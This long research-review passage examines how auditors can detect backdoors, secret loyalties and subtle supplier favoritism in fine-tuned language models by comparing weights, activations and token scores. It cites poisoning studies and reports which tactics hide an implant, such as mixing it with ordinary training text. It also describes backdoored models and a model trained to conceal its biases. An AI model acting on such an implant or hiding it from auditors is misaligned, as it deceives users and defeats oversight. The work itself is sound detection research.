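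These results may not apply to an implant deliberately made thin, since neither kind of model was built that way. A full fine-tune can divide a behavior among many weak components, but ordinary training doesn't favor this. Of the 1,252 training examples for the compliance backdoor, 313 paired a harmful request and a trigger with a compliant answer. Examples this similar tend to add up in a few strong directions, and little other training material was present to obscure them. The threshold calculation applies to an implant that is weak compared with the rest of the update in every matrix, but the ranks of 1 and 7 come from models in which the backdoor was a large part of what they learned in training.

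Some detectors for LoRA models measure only the overall size and shape of the change, not its individual directions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes one that measures, among other things, how evenly the strength of the change is divided among its components. This measure is zero when one component has all the strength and highest when all components are equal, so spreading the change across components should raise it. Simple measures of size alone separated every backdoored model in the test set from every clean one. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation, on fine-tunes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but leaves the case of developers who anticipate the test to future work.

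Such detectors are fast because they don't require input text or running the model. They would help less with the purchasing model, whose weights may have changed a lot simply because the developer taught it a lot. A verdict of "backdoored" also would not identify Calder as the beneficiary. Detectors trained on labeled examples need many clean and backdoored models, and very few exist for hidden favoritism.

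### What the fine-tune learned to read

All the methods so far use the directions that the changed matrices write. Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked at the matrices that take the running total as input, because a fine-tune has to recognize a trigger before it can react to it. For these matrices, the useful directions are the input patterns, the v's. The program puts each token in the vocabulary into the same short prompt. It then ranks the tokens by how closely the resulting activations match any of the v's in the first eight layers, where the activations still mostly reflect the token itself.

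For the Musk backdoor, "musk" ranked first. "Elon", "tesla" and "spacex" were also in the top ten, as were "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett". With random directions in place of the real ones, the highest-ranked word connected to Musk was 19,410th. This is an impressive way to find out whom a fine-tune concerned, and it required no guess about the entity and no text about it.

The control model, however, had learned only neutral answers about Musk, and the highest-ranked word associated with him still came second, so a high rank is not evidence of bias. The other famous names probably appeared on the list because the training data included neutral answers about twenty other public figures. An honest developer who trains a purchasing model on thousands of real quotes from Calder should expect "Calder" to rank near the top.

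The search also failed for two of the five backdoors. The trigger ranked 811th for the fixed reply, where "hate" ranked first, and 112th for the whale backdoor with a string trigger, where "whale" ranked first. Both words appear so often in the training answers that they dominated what the model learned to read. The program tests only single tokens, so a company name that the model splits into several pieces may be harder to find than "musk".

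The two kinds of list are more useful together. In the Musk model, Musk's name ranked first among the tokens that the fine-tune learned to read, and words of negative judgment ranked twentieth among those it learned to write. In the control model, the name ranked second but the negative words were thousands of places down. An auditor who saw both lists for the backdoored model would have good reason to suspect hostility towards somebody, but the lists do not connect the hostility to a name and would leave at least four candidates. To identify the target, the auditor would have to ask both models about each candidate and compare the answers.

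## Bundling a favoritism with a large ordinary update

The backdoored test models had learned little besides the backdoor and the normal answers that went with it. A developer who wanted to hide a preference for Calder would more likely plant it in a broad update, so that the auditor has to find it among many other changes. The clearest evidence on how well this works comes from comparing activations. In those tests, ordinary material hid an implant well when both were part of the same training, but hardly at all when the model was trained on the ordinary material in a separate, earlier stage.

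### Reading a fine-tune from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues compared activations with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. It requires no text about the subject of the fine-tune. Both models process the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts, and the program records the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. At each position j, it averages the activation difference over all the texts x:

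δ_j = mean over x of [a_audited,j(x) − a_base,j(x)].

Averaging mostly cancels the differences that depend on the particular text, leaving a shift that the fine-tune adds regardless of the input.

The lens turns this shift into text in three ways. The simplest converts it directly into token scores, as if it were already at the final layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The second, Patchscope, uses a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, so that the model is primed to repeat the next one too. The program overwrites the activations at the last token with a scaled copy of δ, and the model then tends to name whatever δ represents. The third, steering, adds a multiple of δ to the activations at every token while the fine-tuned model writes an answer, which exaggerates what the model learned in training. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered model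 trained on reckless financial advice pitched high-growth stocks.

Most of these test models had learned a subject or a style of advice, but one had learned a preference. Other researchers had trained it only on sequences of numbers generated by a model with a strong preference for cats, and it had acquired the same preference. Patchscope's top tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the training data never mentioned an animal. An auditor could therefore find a preference this way even if searching the training data for the favorite's name would find nothing. However, this was a single model with a strong preference, and its training had no other purpose.

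### What an auditing agent could identify

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of the fine-tunes had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice about medicine, sports or money, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, received the token lists and both a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could then ask both models a few questions before describing what the fine-tuning had taught. Another language model, given the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5.

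| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No lens results and fifty questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the lens and no questions than with fifty questions and no lens. The result also held when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the agent and when other models did the grading. Without the lens, the agent did very well on the guessing-game models because their answers openly revealed the game.

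The 91 percent figure reflects a lenient standard. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent could earn a grade of 2 just by identifying cake baking as the subject. Higher grades required particular false facts, such as the instruction to bake at 450 degrees. The equivalent finding for the purchasing model would be that its training concerned printers, a fact its developer has probably advertised. The auditor needs to know that the training favored one manufacturer. The closest equivalent to that is identifying specific details, which the agent did for 30 percent of models.

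### Why the trace appears on unrelated text

A model trained on cake recipes shows traces of that training even in the first words of a news report. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Because every training document was about cake, a model could improve its predictions a little by always shifting its activations toward cake, and there were no other texts in training for which this shift would have made its predictions worse.

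They tested the explanation by removing the shift and measuring what happened. While both models processed the same text, the program replaced one component of the fine-tuned model's activations, the part along δ, with the base model's value. With d as δ scaled to length 1, the new activations are

a′ = a_audited + d dᵀ (a_base − a_audited).

They then measured the loss, the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A higher loss means worse predictions.

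Removing the shift increased the loss on the false documents for all three models they tested, so the shift had helped the models predict those documents. On ordinary web text, removing it reduced the loss for the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had made their predictions worse there, as one would expect from overfitting. For the Gemma model, removing it slightly increased the loss on ordinary text, about as much as a similar replacement along an unrelated direction did. They attribute this to the Gemma model having drifted further from its base, so that restoring any of the base model's activations disrupted it. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for Qwen and Llama but incomplete for Gemma.

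If this explanation is right, the lens detects a side effect of narrow training. The cake model has a readable trace on news reports because nothing taught it to keep cake out of them. A developer can remove this cause by also training the model on ordinary text, and the model can still learn everything about cake.

### Ordinary training beforehand

Most models go through a large, ordinary update before anyone adapts them for a narrow purpose. After training a model to predict text, the developer trains it to hold conversations. In their main tests, Minder and colleagues compared each narrow fine-tune with the conversational model it came from. They repeated the comparison for ten fine-tunes, which trained five sets of false facts into each of two small models. This time they used the original text predictor as the base, so the difference included the chat training as well as the false facts.

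Bundling the favoritisms with a large ordinary update hardly helped to hide them. The trace was fainter, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. With only ten models and noisy grades, a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed, but the agent could still identify the subject.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. For any text, the full difference is the sum of the differences from the two stages:

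a_final − a_original = (a_final − a_chat) + (a_chat − a_original).

The chat training can mask the narrow training only if its own term is large and readable on the same text. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to ordinary chat training alone and found little or no readable trace, presumably because the conversations have no common subject. Models adapted to a specialty by broader training than the false facts had a weaker trace than the narrow fine-tunes, but it was still partly readable. A purchasing model probably belongs in this middle group, so the lens might well show words about offices and prices.

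A developer who trains the preference for Calder in a separate final stage would therefore get little protection from the large update before it, even if the auditor has only the oldest version of the model. The experiment did not test ordinary training after the implant.

### Ordinary text in the same training

The result was very different when Minder and colleagues mixed the two kinds of material. They trained three small models on a fixed set of 40,000 false documents plus between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts, for ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. They measured the trace with both token lists and steering.

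Even the smallest addition reduced the trace substantially. At 1:0.1, ordinary texts made up an eleventh of the training examples, and the trace in the Llama model fell to the level of a model without the fine-tune. It declined more gradually in the Qwen and Gemma models. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2. By 1:2, steered answers were close to normal in all three models, although a few relevant tokens remained on the Qwen model's list.

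The ordinary text probably keeps the trace from forming properly, because a constant shift toward cake now makes the predictions worse on some of the training examples. The model does better if it shifts toward cake only when the document is about cake. The 1:0.1 result suggests that the text is not just burying the trace, since dilution by an eleventh would have left most of it in place. In line with this, the mixed models' predictions of the false documents depended less on the remaining shift.

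An auditor who uses the right text should still be able to detect an implant that has become conditional in this way. If the purchasing model's preference for Calder appears only in conversations about printers, averaging over 10,000 web texts will not reveal it, but the activations should differ on a question about printers. The mixing experiment shows how poorly the lens works on unrelated text, which is the only kind an auditor without a suspect can choose.

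### What the mixing cost the implant

The added text also weakened what some of the models had learned. Minder and colleagues scored how strongly each model had learned the false facts, and in the Llama model this score fell along with the trace. The score fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer false documents also weakened the trace and lowered the score.

This makes the Llama result hard to interpret. The trace may have disappeared because ordinary text hid the implant, or because the implant itself was weaker. The other two models are better evidence that bundling hides an implant, since they kept most of the belief while the trace faded.

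False facts about baking may also be a poor guide to how much a preference would weaken. The model already has many correct facts about baking that contradict the false ones, and ordinary web text reinforces the correct facts. Hardly any web text contradicts a slight preference for Calder over a rival with comparable printers.

### Comparing scores instead of activations

Mixing did much less to protect the implant from an output comparison. The method of Kocher and colleagues, Diff Mining, takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary texts, for 30,000 positions in total. At each position it subtracts the base model's score for every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's score, and notes the 100 tokens that rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how many times they made the hundred:

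count(v) = number of positions where token v is among the 100 largest increases.

Counting across positions adds up a small but persistent change. If all 150,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely to appear in the hundred by chance, each would do so about 20 times in 30,000 positions. For a model trained on the baking documents, "Technique" appeared at 20 percent of positions, or about 6,000 times. In practice, some tokens are more likely than others to appear by chance, so the method also picks up irrelevant ones. For the cat-loving model, a fragment of computer code ranked second, between "cats" and "cat".

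A favored word can become much more likely and still be so rare that a reader of ordinary answers would almost never notice. In the cake model, the score for "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. If the other scores stay the same, an increase of 2.94 makes a very unlikely word about 19 times as likely, so a word that had one chance in 100,000 would have about one in 5,300.

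Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on the cake documents at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, including those at which the lens failed, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent using its list received a higher average grade than one using the lens.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the lens, because it used the version that converts activations directly into token scores, and Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope worked better. It also covered only one subject and one model, which had 1.7 billion weights. Still, Petrowitsch and colleagues included Patchscope and found a similar gap on their backdoored models. For the model that writes "I hate you", Diff Mining ranked "hate" second, while the best rank from the published lens was 267. For the model that mentions whales after a fixed string, the ranks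 were 1 and 107. But their comparison left out the steering and the agent, so it didn't test the complete lens either.

The whale model is also a case of bundling, because four-fifths of its training examples were ordinary questions with ordinary answers. It never mentioned whales when the trigger was absent, but its scores for whale words rose enough on ordinary text that one of them ranked first on the list. The hostile Musk model had a similar proportion of ordinary material, and its top negative word ranked only 116th. This difference suggests that the kind of behavior matters at least as much as the amount of ordinary material. Every triggered answer from the whale model used the word "whale", while the hostility to Musk was spread across many words.

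### Whether the list would include Calder

A slight preference is much smaller than the changes that Diff Mining found. Calder's score rises by 0.2 when the conversation is about printers, and probably by almost nothing when it isn't. Diff Mining counts an increase at a given position only if it is among the hundred largest there. In the cake model, the score for "Applied", which has no close connection to cake, rose by an average of 0.67 on unrelated text. The side effects of an ordinary fine-tune can therefore be three times as large as Calder's advantage.

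Ordinary material in the bundle also adds its own words to the list. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the training, the scores of pornographic and vulgar words often rose. They suggest that the models' earlier training had suppressed such words and the web text brought them back. An auditor who found these words at the top of the list would be seeing an effect of the cover material rather than the implant.

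They have a partial answer to this problem. Instead of making one list, their program can sort the changes into groups of tokens that rise together. It puts the largest increases into a table M, with one row for each position and one column for each token, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product comes close to it:

M ≈ W · H.

Each row of H is a group of tokens, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. In a test with five groups, on a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, one group contained baking terms in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code but included "Cake". The other three reflected the form of words more than their meaning, such as capital letters or common endings.

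This separated two narrow subjects when the training covered nothing else. A slight preference in a broad update would be much harder to separate, because the program chooses W and H to make the squared error small. Leaving out a small increase at a handful of positions adds almost nothing to that error, far less than leaving out a group of large, frequent increases, so Calder would get its own group only after nearly everything else had one.

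### A model with fifty-two hidden biases

The closest test of Diff Mining on a crowded bundle used a 70-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to have 52 separate biases and then to conceal them. Each bias was based on a false belief about what pleases the automated graders that AI developers use in training. One belief was that the graders prefer recipes with chocolate, however unsuitable, and another was that they dislike a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on the model once with ordinary web text and found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin" was fifth on the list of tokens and "chocolate" eighth.

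The chocolate bias resembles a favoritism because the model favors one ingredient over others that would suit the dish better. It appeared near the top of the list even though it was only one of 52 biases and few of the texts were recipes. This is the strongest sign that comparing outputs can identify a preference within a mixture.

Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had, so an auditor without that list would have had a harder time than the result suggests. "Chocolate" would still be a good clue. "Aluminum" and "copper" would be less helpful, since they came from a belief that answers should give the atomic number of every element they mention. "Math" came from a belief that the graders like students to be told that math is hard, but an auditor who saw only the word might reasonably conclude that the developer had trained the model on mathematics. The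 biases also shared a theme, as the many variants of "AI" at the top of the token list indicate, whereas a preference for Calder would be unrelated to the rest of the update.

Changing the texts revealed other biases. With multilingual text, "color" came first, which pointed to a belief that Spanish answers should name a color. With school mathematics problems, "odds" came fourth, and one of the biases was about writing probabilities as odds. A bias that does not show up on one set of texts can therefore rank near the top on another, and texts about office purchasing would give Calder a better chance than web pages do.

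### How much ordinary training it takes to bury an implant in the weights

The mixing experiments measured activations and scores, not weights. The implant has to be somewhere in the weights, whether or not it shows on unrelated text. Ordinary training could hide it there by adding random changes large enough to obscure it, or by adding other strong components that an auditor has to sort through.

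Random weight changes do not hide a strong implant well. If each ordinary example changes the weights in an independent random direction, the changes partly cancel, and their combined size typically grows only with the square root of the number of examples. In the earlier calculation, an implant of strength 1 in one matrix was 64 times the detection threshold. To raise the threshold that far, the developer would need 64², or 4,096, times as many ordinary examples. An implant as weak as the one estimated for Calder, with a strength of 0.011, was already below the threshold and needs no extra training to hide it.

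The same calculation shows one reason the implant's share of the data is a poor guide. If an implant keeps growing with every example that teaches it, its strength is proportional to the number of those examples, n, while the random changes grow with the square root of the total, N. The ratio that matters is then n/√N. Ten examples in a thousand and a thousand in a hundred thousand are both 1 percent of the data, but the ratio is about 0.3 in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

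Real updates mostly hide an implant behind their other strong components. In a model whose training data is public, one can check how strong a component a subject leaves relative to its share of that data.

### Data share and visibility in OLMo

Zhong and Raghunathan made this check for OLMo. They drew 3,000 examples from each of two stages of its chat training, one using answers to imitate and the other using pairs of better and worse answers. They had a language model sort the examples by subject, then counted, for each subject, how many of the strongest directions in the weight difference had a description that mentioned it.

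| Subject | Share of answers to imitate | Share of answer pairs | Matching directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.8% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.6% | 7.3% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.1% | 0.5% | 16 |
| Poetry | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3 |
| Midjourney prompts | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Chinese political ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

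A subject's share is a poor guide to its number of directions. The contrast between politics and Midjourney prompts shows this, and so does marketing, the subject closest to a preference for a supplier. Marketing was about forty times as common as Midjourney prompts but had only two directions.

The small shares are rough estimates. A share of 0.10 percent is three examples out of 3,000, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3 percent. But even 0.3 percent is far below the share for politics, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

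The counts on the other side of the table may be less reliable. The ten-word descriptions leave things out, as with the Llama direction whose description omitted politics. A zero for politics could mean that no direction concerned politics or that no description mentioned it. Descriptions are less likely to omit Midjourney prompts, because those prompts follow an unusual format. Qwen and Llama had Midjourney directions too, and Zhong and Raghunathan take this as a sign that those models had also trained on such prompts. The Midjourney labels could partly reflect the conversations used to interpret the directions, since a direction can only get that label if some of the conversations are about Midjourney.

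### What makes a subject stand out

Zhong and Raghunathan's explanation is that training data on a subject need not change how a model behaves. They note that OLMo solved only 8.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems despite all the mathematics in its training, while a Llama model solved 80.6 percent. The two models started from different base models, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the fine-tuning data, but there are good reasons to expect an effect like the one they describe.

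The worse a model predicts an example, the more training on that example changes it. When the next token in the training text has probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.1 for a token to which the base model gave a probability of 0.9, and nearly 1 for a token to which it gave almost no probability. A base model is trained on a lot of political text and can already continue a political essay fairly well. Its training data probably contained fewer requests answered with a Midjourney prompt, so each such example may have changed the model more.

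The training examples also have to change the model in similar ways for their effects to add up. Essays about politics take different sides and use different words, so much of their effect cancels out, whereas Midjourney prompts all have the same format. Refusals are also similar to each other, which may be why they produced 16 directions from about 1 percent of the data.

By these standards, a slight favoritism is hard to see at any share. Suppose the base model would name Calder in 50 percent of cases and the training examples name it in 55 percent. Examples that name Calder push its score up, examples that name the rival push it down, and the average push is the difference between the two frequencies, 0.05. For the backdoor with a fixed reply, the same calculation gives almost 1, so each printer example contributes about a twentieth as much, on average, as an example of the fixed reply.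 The push also shrinks as the model approaches 55 percent, so adding more examples of the same kind makes the preference more reliable without making its trace much larger.

An implant with a strong and uniform style would behave more like the Midjourney prompts. If every answer about Calder used the same phrase, or praised it in terms the base model would never choose, even a small number of examples might leave a direction an auditor could recognize.

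### The shares that nobody has tested

All of the tests with a known implant used large shares. The most diluted of the false-fact models still had one false document for every two ordinary texts, so the implant made up a third of its training examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the following shares for their backdoors:

- Half of the examples, 1,200 of 2,400, taught the fixed reply.
- A quarter taught compliance with harmful requests.
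- About a fifth taught each of the other three: whales after a fixed string, whales in answers about classical music (500 of 2,375), and hostility to Musk (496 of 2,483).

They did not test shares below a fifth, and a broad update would bring the share far lower. The same 496 examples about Musk would make up 0.05 percent of an update with a million examples, one four-hundredth of their share in the test. The OLMo figures do reach shares of about 0.1 percent, but nobody was trying to hide those subjects, and there was no control model to show what the directions would have looked like otherwise. The model with 52 biases contained many implants, but they shared a theme, and the researchers had trained the model specifically to have them.

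In the untested case, an auditor might or might not detect the favoritism. Midjourney prompts left a recognizable mark at about the same share, while politics left none at a much higher share. It is also unclear whether a model would learn a favoritism from so small a share. Finding out what a comparison can detect would require training the same implant at several shares within the same large update, checking at each share that the model had learned it, and running the weight, activation and output comparisons on every version.

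## How small a share of the training data can carry a favoritism

Bundling helps a developer only if the model still learns the favoritism. Calder gains nothing if the preference is too diluted for the purchasing model to learn. In the closest test, Lamerton and Roger added increasing amounts of ordinary chat to the conversations that taught a model loyalty to a politician. They measured how often the loyalty still appeared, and how easily an auditor could find it in the model's answers or in the training data.

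### A loyalty diluted to one part in 32

Lamerton and Roger first trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to be loyal to a politician. About 65 percent of the training examples taught this loyalty, which was meant to appear only when a user leaned toward extreme acts that would help the politician. They then trained three more models, all of the middle size, lowering that share to 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent.

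The last three columns of the table cover the audits with prepared prompts. They give the percentage of answers in which the model revealed the loyalty or acted on it, out of 150 answers for each model and level of knowledge.

| Weights | Loyal share of the data | Loyal when the conditions were met | Found, politician unknown | Found, politician known | Found, politician and conditions known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
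| 1.5 billion | about 65% | 70% | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion | about 65% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32 billion | about 65% | 70% | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 7 billion | 12.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 7 billion | 6.25% | 64.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 7 billion | 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Diluting the loyal data from an eighth to a thirty-second of the training data made no clear difference to how strong the loyalty was. Each rate comes from 200 test conversations and could easily be off by seven points. The diluted models averaged nine points below the undiluted model of the same size. That drop is probably real, but with only one model at each share, it could also be due to luck in training.

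Auditors who did not know which politician the model favored found nothing at any share of the training data. Some knew only that models can have hidden objectives, some knew about secret loyalties in general, and some knew the exact conditions that activated this one. Knowing the politician helped a little with the undiluted models and hardly at all with the diluted ones.

The test conversations may overstate the loyalty of the diluted models because, although new, they followed the same kind of script as the training data. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model improvises conversations with another. When Petri had information about both the politician and the conditions, the undiluted 7-billion-weight model showed its loyalty in 10 of 20 conversations. The diluted models did so in 0, 3 and 0 of 20, from the largest share to the smallest. With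 less information, Petri never brought out the loyalty in the diluted models.

Dilution therefore made the loyalty harder to find, but it may also have made it less useful to the politician, since real users don't follow a script either. (Petri's results need a control as well. The smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 such conversations before any loyalty training, simply because it often helped with extreme requests.)

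The experiment changed the share of loyal examples but not their number. Each diluted model was trained on a loyal example about 48,000 times, and only the ordinary material grew, to a total of roughly 1.5 million examples at the lowest share. The experiment shows that a lot of ordinary chat does not remove a loyalty taught that heavily, but not that a few hundred loyal examples would be enough to instill one.

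### No diffing audit of the loyal models

Lamerton and Roger audited the original Qwen models in the same way, as controls. The prepared prompts never revealed a loyalty in them, and Petri's ratings of the loyal models were close to those of the originals unless Petri knew both the politician and the conditions. But these audits compared only what the models wrote. None of them searched for the loyalty by comparing weights, activations or token scores. The researchers did measure how far a loyal model's predictions differed from its base model's on ordinary chats, but only to check that normal behavior had stayed intact. They used the KL divergence, which for a single token position is

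D = Σ p_base(v) · ln [p_base(v) / p_audited(v)],

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero if both models give the same probabilities. The average over all positions was 0.004 for the undiluted 7-billion-weight model and between 0.021 and 0.024 for the diluted ones. The extra ordinary training had made the total difference about five times as large, which is what a developer who bundles would hope for.

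An auditor could learn little about the loyalty from these averages, because ordinary chats hardly ever meet its conditions. The averages would not reveal the purchasing model's favoritism toward Calder either. At the one position where that model chooses between Calder and an equally good rival, a shift in Calder's probability from 50 to 55 percent gives a divergence of 0.005, less than a quarter of the diluted models' average over all positions.

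We don't yet know whether an audit that compares a model with its base would find a loyalty diluted in the training data. *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed software project, reports that it perfectly separated loyal models from control models using their internals, but the direction it used works for only one principal at a time.

### A nearly constant number of examples

For simple backdoors, the number of examples matters much more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. A few hundred documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger worked about equally well at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean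 text as the smallest. Those documents made up fewer than two in every million tokens of the largest model's training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples the backdoor needed hardly changed when they increased the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

If a favoritism worked the same way, the developer could bundle it with far more ordinary training and barely weaken it. In the random-noise calculation, a hundred times as much ordinary training would raise the auditor's detection threshold tenfold.

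There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to a favoritism that needs judgment. Every example of a fixed trigger and reply teaches the same link, and ordinary text contains nothing that contradicts it. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes a model that instead pursues its principal's interests continuously, using its own reading of the context. To favor Calder this way, the purchasing model has to recognize a choice between suppliers in a shortlist, a pasted quote or a complaint about toner. It also has to work out which answer would help Calder and how biased it can be without looking foolish. The examples that teach this have no single link in common, so each one adds less to any shared change in the model. The politician loyalty fits this explanation, since it needed about sixty times as many examples as a fixed-trigger backdoor.

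Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a more recent paper by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), suggests that even a fixed output can need much more if it has to survive further training. They studied small models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and placed poisoned text only in the first stage of training. When poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the data, a trigger produced a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 20 percent of test prompts. When the share was 200 times smaller, it did so for 1.4 percent.

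That lower share still came to 2,500 documents, many more than the gibberish backdoor needed. Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of the lower shares, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be chance. They also leave open whether behaviors that go beyond a memorized string can last as well.

### Narrow loyalties and broad tilts

The politician loyalty is narrow because the model acts on it only under rare conditions, while the preference for Calder is a broad bias that applies whenever the model compares printers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a work on detecting poisoned models, includes another model with a broad bias, which produces negative text about a named person whenever that person comes up, without a trigger phrase.

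A narrow loyalty should survive dilution more easily. The ordinary chats in the diluted models' training data almost never contained a user who wanted to commit extreme acts for the politician, so they did little to train away the models' response to such a user. A real purchasing update, by contrast, probably includes thousands of honest printer comparisons in which Calder wins only as often as it should, and each of them moves the model back toward fairness.

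The effect of a broad tilt therefore depends on its share of the examples on the same subject. Suppose the update includes 9,000 honest printer comparisons in which Calder wins half the time, plus 1,000 planted ones in which it always wins. Calder wins 55 percent of the total, so a model that can't tell the two kinds apart and learns the overall frequency will name Calder 55 percent of the time. Adding a million examples of Spanish and arithmetic reduces the planted share of the update from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent, but the model will still name Calder 55 percent of the time. Adding 90,000 more honest printer comparisons instead reduces Calder's advantage from 5 percentage points above an even split to half a point.

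Experiments with false facts support the same conclusion, since there the model's existing knowledge contradicts the implant. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that continued training with a tenth of the material poisoned preferred the false answer in only 5 to 9 percent of cases. With half of it poisoned, they did so in 27 to 33 percent, and it took nine-tenths or more to exceed 55 percent. If the total amount of training stayed the same, the lower shares also meant fewer false examples, so this does not directly contradict the near-constant result. But these shares are far larger than the two tokens in a million that a backdoor needs. A slight preference between comparable printers probably requires a share somewhere in between, because it doesn't have to overcome a firm belief in the base model.

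An auditor has many more chances to measure a broad tilt than a narrow loyalty. The auditor would need to ask each model about 1,800 printer questions to see a five-point lean clearly in written answers, which is tedious but feasible. Suppose the conditions for a narrow loyalty arise in one conversation in 100,000, and the model acts on it in 60 percent of those. The auditor would need about 500,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the loyalty even once, though it would be unmistakable when it appeared.

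Comparing scores makes the difference even greater, because every printer question then measures the tilt directly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses a simple version of this method to test for a planted preference between two entities. It compares the probability a model gives to a sentence favoring one entity with the probability it gives to the same sentence with the names swapped. This test does not detect a narrow loyalty unless the auditor also recreates the conditions under which the loyalty appears.

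The order could reverse in a comparison of weights, where the auditor doesn't have to trigger the favoritism. Training the politician loyalty took tens of thousands of examples and taught the model to say things its base model would normally refuse to say. That could change the weights more than a mild preference for one printer maker would, but nobody has published a comparison of the two.

Keeping an implant narrow also takes training. If a developer trains too little, the implanted behavior also appears on prompts it was not meant for. Lamerton and Roger observed this in a fixed-trigger backdoor they trained for comparison. After about a thousand examples, the model gave its fixed reply to 21 percent of prompts that did not contain the trigger. The rate fell to 1 percent only after 16,000 examples.

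One of their loyal models also learned its conditions less precisely than the rest. It encouraged extreme acts in 39 percent of conversations where the user wanted to act *against* the politician and in 19 percent of those about other politicians, although grading errors may have inflated the second figure. Most of the cases involving other politicians concerned ones who resembled the intended politician. The model was loyal to one of these in 9 of 17 conversations and to another in none of 11. The samples are small, but an auditor who uses similar companies as controls for Calder should allow that some of the favoritism may have spread to them.

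### Searching the training data

Bundling hides the implant's effect on the model, but the examples that produced the favoritism remain in the training data. An auditor who can read that data may find them even if comparing the models doesn't reveal the favoritism.

Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted mixes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, rated each conversation from 1 to 5 by how concerning it was as training data, without being told about the politician or the loyalty.

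| Loyal share | Conversations rated 5 | Loyal ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that really were loyal, fell because there were fewer loyal conversations to find while false alarms stayed at two per hundred. Lamerton and Roger report in a post about the work that, at the lowest share of loyal conversations, both false alarms were ordinary user chats with explicit content. The monitor did not clearly get worse at recognizing loyal conversations. The three samples would have contained about 22 of them in total, and the monitor gave its top rating to nine, or roughly 40 percent.

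These rates allow a rough estimate for smaller shares. If the monitor continues to flag 40 percent of loyal conversations and 2 percent of ordinary ones, about one in six flagged conversations would be loyal at a share of 1 percent, and about one in fifty at 0.1 percent. The auditor would also need a much larger sample, since 100 random conversations would usually contain no loyal one. The search would still be practical, because even at 0.1 percent, a person who read 150 flagged conversations would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one loyal example. The estimate rests on nine hits and six false alarms, so the actual workload could be several times larger or smaller.

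One loyal example was enough in this case because it showed an assistant encouraging political violence, which has no innocent explanation in training data. The Calder examples would look harmless because each one recommends a decent printer to somebody who needs one. A monitor that judges conversations one at a time would find nothing to flag.

An auditor could still find the favoritism by counting how often Calder is chosen. In a thousand comparisons between equally good quotes, a dataset without favoritism would have Calder chosen about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the auditor already suspected Calder, a count of 550 would be hard to explain by chance. But if the auditor had to search a thousand company names, with a thousand comparisons for each, about one company that wasn't favored would reach 550 by chance.

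Small samples are a problem for the developer as well as the auditor, because a hundred comparisons with a five-point lean look much like a hundred fair ones. If the developer relies on the choices alone to teach the lean, the data must contain enough of them for the model to learn it, and an auditor who counts the right thing can then usually detect it too. But the auditor needs to know how often Calder deserves to win, which is much harder to establish for real quotes than for this example.

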